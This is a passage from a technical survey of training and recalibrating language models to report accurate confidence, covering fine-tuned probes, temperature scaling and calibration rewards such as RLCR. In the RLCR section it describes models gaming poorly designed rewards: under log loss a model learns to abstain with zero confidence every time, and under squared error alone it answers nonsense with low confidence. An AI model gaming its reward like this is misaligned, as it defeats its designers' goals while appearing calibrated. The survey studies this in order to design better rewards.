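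GPT-3 might only have learned that some kinds of problem are harder. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression scored about the same as the written confidence on Multi-answer (0.297 against 0.290, where lower is better) but worse on Multiply-divide (0.177 against 0.127). These surface features could therefore account for the result on Multi-answer but not for the one on Multiply-divide. Putting fifty examples in the prompt gave nearly the same calibration as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had most of the relevant information and needed only to learn how to report it.

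### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, given only the question. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". It comes from an extra output added to the model. This output has no useful value before training, so there is no original confidence to rescale. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model on these labels with log loss.

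The table shows how a 52-billion-parameter model did after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. The LAMBADA task is to predict the missing last word of a passage.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
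| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Calibration was very good on trivia but often poor elsewhere, mostly because the model was underconfident. On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia already separated problems it could solve from those it couldn't, so a post-hoc correction fitted to some arithmetic problems would probably have removed much of its calibration error. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 from always giving 0.50. Recalibration could also have corrected these low probabilities, but it could not have improved the AUROC of 0.606, which rose only with training on LAMBADA.

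P(IK) also depends more on a question's general difficulty than on what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

### Three ways to learn from grades

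In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge a specific answer. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The models answered questions from 16 datasets, which gave about 20,000 graded answers, 2,000 of which were reserved for fitting temperatures.

Multiple-choice answers can be graded by matching the letter. For open-ended answers, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the response with the reference answer. On five MMLU subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' estimates by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and elementary mathematics. Fine-tuning on these grades trains the model's confidence to predict how GPT-3.5 Turbo will grade an answer, so the confidence could look well calibrated in the study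 and still be several points off when humans grade the answers.

The study compared three ways of predicting the grade.

| Method | What training changes | How it gives a confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small network on the frozen model's last-layer features | The network's output |
| LoRA | The same network, plus adapters inside the model | The network's output |
| LoRA with prompt | Adapters inside the model | The probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct |

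The original model still produces the answers, and the adapters are active only when it judges them. Kapoor and colleagues also penalised the adapted model for moving too far from the original model's predictions on the answer text. This penalty cut the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

### Comparison with rescaled baselines

Kapoor and colleagues used the untrained model's own P(True) as the main baseline. They applied temperature scaling to it, the other baselines and the trained methods before computing ECE, which makes the study much more informative than one that compares a fine-tuned model with raw confidence. They tested mainly on MMLU, which was not among the 16 training datasets, using both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the options.

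Fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC over the baselines. The gain in AUROC is the stronger evidence because P(True) compares only two options, so no temperature can change how it ranks the answers. On open-ended questions, even the worst fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B, had a much higher AUROC than the best model that wasn't fine-tuned. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler baselines, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

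The ECE results are less decisive because temperature scaling can't correct a general tendency to answer "True". Platt scaling can, so it would have been a fairer baseline for ECE. Another baseline, agreement among ten sampled answers, was often well calibrated but discriminated poorly. Verbalized confidence, also used as a baseline, discriminated about as well as the weaker fine-tuning methods but stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

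*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) provides a more recent example of good calibration with little discrimination. A single temperature removed most of the ECE of Jais, one of the two models tested, by moving nearly every confidence close to the model's overall accuracy. Jais's AUROC was still only 0.58 to 0.60.

### What the frozen probe controls for

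The probe learns from the same grades as the LoRA versions but doesn't change the model's weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing the weights. On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe beat the baselines. On open-ended questions, LoRA with a prompt did clearly better than the probe. This is good evidence that changing the weights helped, but it doesn't show that the frozen model lacked the information, because the probe uses only the last layer. A more powerful probe, or one on earlier layers, might recover more.

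The probe may not measure anything specific to the model that answered. Kapoor and colleagues trained similar classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings, which contain nothing about the answering model's internal state, and these did about as well as the probe. To test how much the question alone reveals, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades. A model trained this way could learn which questions tend to be hard but not how to check an answer. It matched the probe but did much worse than the model trained on the real answers, so LoRA with a prompt seems to learn something about whether an answer fits its question.

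After training, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did, so this skill isn't self-knowledge either. Whether a model uses information about itself or simply grades the answer matters little when comparing fine-tuning with temperature scaling, since neither is possible from the original confidence alone. But the result does mean that a stronger model could provide the confidence for a weaker one that hasn't been fine-tuned.

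### Transfer to new subjects and formats

The training data contained almost no social science, yet the fine-tuned models did about as well on social science questions as on other parts of MMLU. Confidence also transferred between question formats. LoRA with a prompt did almost as well when trained on one format and tested on the other, although transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder, and the probe failed at it. LoRA with a prompt, trained on multiple-choice questions, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended ones.

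Kapoor and colleagues also tested a much larger shift, to 62 easy programming problems. Neither the training data nor the data used to fit the temperature contained code. They calculated the ECEs after temperature scaling.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained and trained | ECE, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.41, 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.66, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.21 |
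| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.47, 0.70 | 0.53, 0.56 |

AUROC rose for all three models, but ECE got slightly worse for two of them. The sample is small, and LLaMA's AUROC depends on only two correct solutions. For the Mistral models, though, the result suggests that discrimination can transfer when calibration doesn't. In that case, fitting a new correction to some graded programs might be enough. A temperature alone wouldn't be sufficient, at least for LLaMA, whose average confidence was a little below 50% while only 3% of its programs were correct.

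### How fine-tuning overfits, and how to repair it

Fine-tuning can improve a model's decisions while damaging its probabilities. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, using five text-classification datasets that ranged from film reviews with two classes to banking queries with 77. They trained LoRA adapters on the correct class, not on grades of the model's own answers, and tested each model on the same kind of text it was trained on.

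Their main score is log loss divided by the log loss of a constant forecast that uses only the frequency of each class, so a score of 1 is no better than ignoring the text. Similarly, they divide the error rate by that of always choosing the most common class. With 32 film reviews for training, fine-tuning cut the normalised error rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0.54 to 0.18 but raised its normalised log loss from 0.80 to 1.00, which means its probabilities had become no more useful than the class frequencies.

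The cause is the kind of overfitting that Guo and colleagues described in image classifiers. Stopping early reduced the log loss but usually lowered accuracy. Fitting a temperature afterwards worked better, without lowering accuracy.

The temperature has to come from examples that the model did not train on, because on its training examples it already looks calibrated and the fitted temperature would be close to 1. Estienne and colleagues avoid giving up scarce data with the following procedure:

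1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Fit a temperature to this model's predictions on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, now on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

The table gives the normalised log loss for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the largest training sets, which ranged from 512 to 2,464 examples. The untrained model was recalibrated with one scale for all classes and a separate shift for each class, which did much better than temperature scaling alone.

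| Dataset | Untrained | Untrained, recalibrated | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 1.49 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| DBPedia | 2.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Banking77 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the untrained model with recalibration beat the fine-tuned model without it, so recalibrating only the untrained model would have made training look harmful. When both are recalibrated, training gives a benefit of 0.19 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.37 on Banking77. With the smallest training sets, these benefits were only 0.06 and 0.10, so training added more to rescaling when there were more labels. However, much of the benefit comes from better decisions. Fine-tuning cut the normalised error rate on Banking77 from 0.88 to 0.13, and log loss doesn't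 separate this improvement from better confidence in the decisions.

Estienne and colleagues state that fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling was the best method in every setting, but their results include an exception. With 32 film reviews, the combination gave the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a normalised log loss of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning alone and 0.32 for no training. The temperature was fitted on only about ten reviews, and the model was wrong on roughly one review in twenty, so it would often have classified all ten correctly. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted temperature falls towards zero in that case, which probably explains the failure. A lower limit of 1 on the temperature would have prevented it.

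### Later versions of the method

More recent work changes the labels, the models that supply the answers, or the form of the confidence. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) returns to confidence written in words, and trains a model to state how likely its answer is to be correct, however it is phrased. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one predictor on the graded answers of many models, which fits the finding that a model has no special advantage in judging itself. It also tests versions given only the question, or the question and the chosen letter, to find which parts of the input help.

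Some kinds of training may not need grades. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state as its confidence the share of its sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. This improved both calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed about the same, including on medical and legal questions outside the training domains. Rescaling the original written confidence could not have produced the higher AUROC. However, one can also sample the untrained model and use the share of agreeing answers directly as the confidence, so the main benefit of training may be that it avoids repeated sampling for each question.

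Frozen probes still perform worse on new kinds of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook language and tested them on three other styles. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, and neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can recover that loss.

*Pinocchio* (2026) applies the graded-answer method to models that return only text. Its trained predictor has an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the models it covers, and Platt scaling with 100 graded examples per model lowers its ECE without changing its AUROC. When the training data omitted an entire domain, recalibration restored calibration in that domain, but the AUROC remained lower. The predictor also performs poorly when correct answers are rare. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the tested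 models answered 17% correctly, and the predictor gave at least half of those correct answers a confidence below 0.20.

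## Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence

Supervised training on graded answers takes the answers as fixed. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together, because the model writes both in one response and the reward can depend on both. Under ordinary RLVR, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model to reason, answer, write an analysis of where it might be wrong, and then write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

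$$R = o - (q - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

### Why the reward favours honest confidence

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer this is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove this as a theorem and extend it to other proper scoring rules. If the penalty is $S(q, o)$ and a right answer earns $\lambda$ points, the incentive to answer correctly survives as long as

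$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For squared error, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is $\log((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite number of points is enough. The table gives the expected reward of an honest model under three versions of the reward.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Squared error only | Correctness with log loss |
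|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With log loss, an answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a lower average reward than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also write −1 with zero confidence. With log loss, it learned to write −1 nearly every time, which gave perfect calibration and no correct predictions. With squared error, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time. On real questions, log loss lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%. One likely reason is that the toy prompt explicitly offered the option of writing −1,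 whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have had to discover a similar strategy during training.

Squared error without the correctness term is also risky, because a model can reduce its error by answering nonsense and reporting low confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a less severe drop with Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy fell from 37% to 13% while its ECE improved to 0.06. The problem doesn't arise when the model judges a fixed claim, such as a biological hypothesis, because it can't choose what to answer.

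The theorem describes the behaviour that earns the highest reward, but training may not reach it. Honest confidence also depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't tell them apart at all, it maximises the reward by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### The HotpotQA experiment

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that training would include questions the model could not answer from the text. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question. The main test used 1,000 other questions with both paragraphs included.

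For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary RLVR and then prompted it for a confidence after each answer. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier and a linear probe on the RLVR model's last layer to predict whether that model's answers were right. The constant in the table is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
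|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, written | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, written | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR, constant 0.63 | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.233 | 0 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR, written | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR cut the ECE from the RLVR model's 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The RLVR model wrote a confidence near 100% after almost every answer, so its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate. Replacing that confidence with 0.63, the model's accuracy, would have removed the whole calibration error. Temperature scaling could do this, because it can move a single value above 0.50 to any other value above 0.50. The fall in ECE is therefore no evidence that RLCR did more than rescaling could.

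The Brier score fell by 0.16, and writing a constant confidence of 0.63 accounts for 0.137 of that. No correction of the RLVR model's written confidence could have produced the remaining 0.02 or the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. The RLCR reward helps explain why the remainder is small. Averaged over many questions, the reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. The RLVR model's average reward was 0.26. Writing 0.63 every time would have raised it to 0.40, and RLCR reached 0.41.

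Even the better discrimination may not have required a new reward. The RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, though the margins of error overlap. These probabilities had a poor Brier score because they were far too high, and Damani and colleagues did not recalibrate them or apply temperature or Platt scaling to any of their models. The separate classifier also came close to RLCR, although it requires running a second large model.

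RLCR looks better on questions like those it trained on, where some or all of the evidence was missing. On 500 of these, it had an accuracy of 44.4%, an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19, while a constant confidence of 44.4% would score 0.247. The answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.61, so RLCR seems to have learned to recognise missing evidence in a way that those probabilities do not reflect. The classifier did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.77.

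The RLVR model was right on 46% of these questions, so a constant fitted to this mixture would have had an ECE of 0.17 on the main test. RLCR also learned from the mixture but had an ECE of 0.03 on the main test. It therefore adapted to the main test's easier questions without labels for them, which a constant cannot do.

### Other models and mathematics

The HotpotQA result is weaker for the other two models that Damani and colleagues trained. The constant in this table equals the RLCR model's accuracy.

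| Model | AUROC, RLVR and RLCR | ECE, RLVR and RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.236 |

All three ECEs fell, but on the Brier score RLCR did no better than the constant for OLMo and did worse than the constant for Qwen3.

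Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three other sets. RLCR reduced the average ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17. Assigning every answer in a test set a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that set would give a Brier score of 0.18. The separate classifier had a better AUROC than RLCR, 0.78 against 0.67.

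RLCR caught up after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC rose to 0.78 and its Brier score fell to 0.14. However, this version lost accuracy outside mathematics because it often found the right answer but wrote an unrelated number instead. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

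### Six unfamiliar test sets

Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets. The averages are below.

| Confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, written | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, written | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
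| RLCR, written | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The AUROC is the study's best evidence for an effect beyond rescaling. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's AUROC was 0.10 higher than the classifier's, compared with 0.03 higher on HotpotQA. AUROC on unfamiliar questions also rose for the other two models, from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen3. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because its confidence has to adapt as its answers change during training, or because one network both answers and estimates confidence. Their experiments don't separate the last two explanations.

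As before, the Brier score and ECE need to be compared with those of a constant confidence. The next table includes two such constants. One is RLCR's accuracy on each test set, which requires labels from that set. The other is 0.62, RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, used for every test set.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR Brier | Brier, constant from same set | Brier, constant from HotpotQA |
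|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

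RLCR clearly gets a better Brier score than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the same test set only on TriviaQA. Someone with enough labels to estimate the accuracy on each test set would, on average, get a better Brier score by using that accuracy instead of RLCR's confidence. But those labels could also be used to correct RLCR's confidence. Removing the average gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence bin would bring RLCR's mean Brier score to about 0.16 or lower, so RLCR should be slightly ahead of RLVR after both models are recalibrated.

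Without new labels, RLCR did better than the constant from HotpotQA on five of the six sets. Its ECE was only slightly lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.24 for the constant. A single number learned on HotpotQA is therefore enough to achieve nearly all of the reduction from the RLVR model's 0.46.

ECE on a single dataset can be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model answered 91% of the questions correctly and, as usual, wrote a confidence near 100%, which gave an ECE of 0.09. RLCR's ECE was 0.30, but its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50, or chance, for the RLVR model.

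The RLCR model was still overconfident on some unfamiliar questions. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different sampled answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that these sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets, though by less than the RLVR model's sums did.

### What the written analysis contributes

RLCR changes the reward and makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues ran the RLCR model without the analysis and the RLVR model with it.

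| Version | HotpotQA: tokens | Brier | ECE | Other datasets: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The RLCR paper concludes that the reward matters much more than the analysis, and that RLCR without analysis keeps most of the benefit at less than half the length. The raw scores support this, but the analysis looks more important when they are compared with the scores from giving every answer the same confidence. Without the analysis, the Brier score of 0.23 on HotpotQA is about what a constant confidence would get (0.236), and the 0.26 on the other datasets is no better than using the HotpotQA constant there. The reward may have taught the model a suitable overall level of confidence, while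 the analysis helped it distinguish answers that were more likely to be correct from those that were less likely. AUROC would test this directly, but the ablation doesn't include it. The model was also trained with the analysis, so leaving it out may have hurt more than training without it would have.

A related experiment suggests that the analysis makes information already in the solution easier to use. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether answers were correct, some from the RLVR model's responses and others from RLCR's responses with the confidence removed. The smaller classifiers did better with RLCR's responses, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, apparently because it was large enough to find signs of a doubtful answer in the solution itself.

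### A temperature of 47.9

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to an RLVR model in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They wanted a model that answers only when it is likely to be right and passes other questions to a person. The order of the confidences is what matters for this purpose, since the user can set the threshold anywhere.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA, was right a little under 60% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The temperature with the lowest log loss was about 47.9. It compressed the full range of confidence from 0 to 1 into 0.38 to 0.62. The model wrote confidences from 0.5 to 1.0, which became 0.50 to 0.62.

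A written confidence of 1.0 must be capped just below 1 before scaling, and the size of this temperature depends partly on that cap. A result of 0.62 at this temperature implies a cap about one ten-billionth below 1. With a cap of 0.99, a temperature of about 9 would also give 0.62. With either cap, scaling lowers the confidences to a plausible level without changing their order. At the strictest possible threshold, the model was right 66.6% of the time on the validation questions, both before and after scaling, and no threshold could reach the 75% target.

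RLCR reached the target on the validation questions but not on the test questions, where 72.2% of its accepted answers were right. Luo and colleagues' own method reached 78.9%. But RLCR accepted only 18 answers to the 1,273 test questions (1.4%), and the other method accepted only 38, so the difference could easily be chance.

Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), rewards only the order of the confidences. In each training batch it ranks all responses by confidence and gives each a weight of approximately

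$$w = -\log(1-\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest confidence to 1 for the highest. A right answer earns $w$ and a wrong one loses $w$. Halfway up the ranking the weight is 0.69, and nine tenths of the way up it is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. RLSR therefore trains only what temperature and Platt scaling cannot provide.

Luo and colleagues measure the result by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the average error rate as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. A lower AURC is better. The averages below cover two versions of HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar datasets from the earlier study.

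| Confidence | HotpotQA: AURC | ECE | Other datasets: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, written | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| RLVR, written | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| RLCR, written | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| RLSR, written | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| RLVR, agreement among eight answers | 0.37 | – | 0.38 |

In this replication, RLCR removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA but only slightly improved how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Its average confidence was 0.45 on questions that all three trained models got right and 0.39 on questions that all three got wrong. RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR ranked its answers barely better than RLVR did, a much weaker result than the AUROC of 0.68 in the original study. Luo and colleagues trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which may have limited what RLCR could learn.

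RLSR's confidence scores are poorly scaled, with an ECE of 0.24 on HotpotQA. Platt scaling could probably correct much of this error without changing how the scores rank answers, but Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature only to the RLVR model.

Agreement among samples ranked answers better than any written confidence did, even though the RLVR model had no training in expressing confidence. Yang and colleagues found something similar on their in-domain questions. RLCR raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.51 under RLVR to 0.75, but agreement among ten answers from the untrained model gave 0.76. The two models had different accuracies, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, as with GPT-4.1-mini, the main benefit of training may be that it avoids repeated sampling.

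### Confidence that hardly follows difficulty

RLCR may improve discrimination unevenly because of the confidence that models state before training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three recent models. All three gave most answers, right or wrong, one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

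Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose the model chooses between fixed confidence values, writing value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value. If $J$ is the average reward over all values, the gradient for the score (logit) of $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training therefore barely changes the probability of a value that the model almost never writes, even if that value would earn much more reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the sizes of the gradients for all the values add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. For a model that writes 0.95 in 99% of cases, this bound is 0.02. The proof treats the scores as separate numbers, whereas a real network shares its weights between contexts, so the proof explains slow learning better than it predicts where learning ends.

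Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared its confidence on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell 39.1 points, from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its mean confidence fell only 9.7 points. Given these falls and the ECEs of 0.08 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on MinervaMath, the model must have been underconfident on the easier set and overconfident on the harder one, so no single temperature could correct both.

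The paper also reports that RLCR lowered the ECE during training without raising the AUROC. After training, however, RLCR had a higher AUROC on the test sets than the untrained model. The difference is probably because training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart on those questions than on a test set that mixes easy and hard ones.

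Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and calculate the share that are right, $s$.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the target $0.5s + 0.5o$, where $o$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Draw the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model practises writing the whole range of confidences.
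4. Fine-tune the model on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in right responses.

If a model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 0.70 for its right responses and 0.20 for its wrong ones. The average target is still 0.40, and the target for a right response is never lower than the target for a wrong one, even across different questions. Without the balancing in step 3, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.

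Wang and colleagues prove that the mixed target keeps 0.40 as the best confidence for such a question under any strictly proper scoring rule. The guarantee applies to a model that outputs a single number, but fine-tuning on text teaches a distribution over numbers. A model that could not distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones would learn to output sometimes 0.70 and sometimes 0.20, which gives a worse Brier score than always outputting 0.40. The reinforcement learning that follows can correct this variation.

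The results below are averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight general ones. All the training used mathematics.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | Brier | ECE | General: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.452 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
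| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.232 | 0.182 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best result on every measure and raised accuracy by nearly two points over RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC, Brier score and ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods, and the gains for RLCR held over three random seeds. On MinervaMath, CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73 and cut its ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. RLCR's mean confidence also followed difficulty more closely, and its rank correlation with accuracy across the eight mathematics datasets rose from 0.62 to 0.95.

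The mathematics results are good evidence of an effect beyond rescaling. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset would produce a mean Brier score of 0.19, much worse than the combination's 0.128, and the AUROC rose as well. On the general datasets, the same approach would score 0.21, better than every version in the table. CalibSFT improved RLCR's Brier score there by 0.08 but its AUROC by only 0.02, so much of the gain is probably from a better overall level of confidence. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE on general questions but lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

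## Two experiments that recalibrate every model before comparing

Damani and colleagues recalibrated none of their models, but two studies from 2026 fitted the same corrections to the models on both sides of their main comparison. One changes reinforcement learning so that a model is less certain of its wrong answers. The other fine-tunes models using their internal representation of ambiguity.

### Why the answer token is almost certain

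In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose from a fixed list of options. They used 500 CommonsenseQA questions for one task and 500 OpenAI Moderation prompts, which the model had to label safe or unsafe, for the other. They also tested on two unfamiliar datasets, OpenBookQA and XSTest. The XSTest prompts check for exaggerated caution. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the answer.

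GRPO made the models more accurate but left this token's probability close to 100%. On moderation prompts, the average error rate was 11.5% and the ECE was 11.3%, about the ECE a model would have if it gave nearly every answer 100% confidence.

The models were already overconfident before training. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of responses. GRPO therefore had almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce. A penalty for moving away from the original model barely helped, cutting the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 24.4% to 23.1%.

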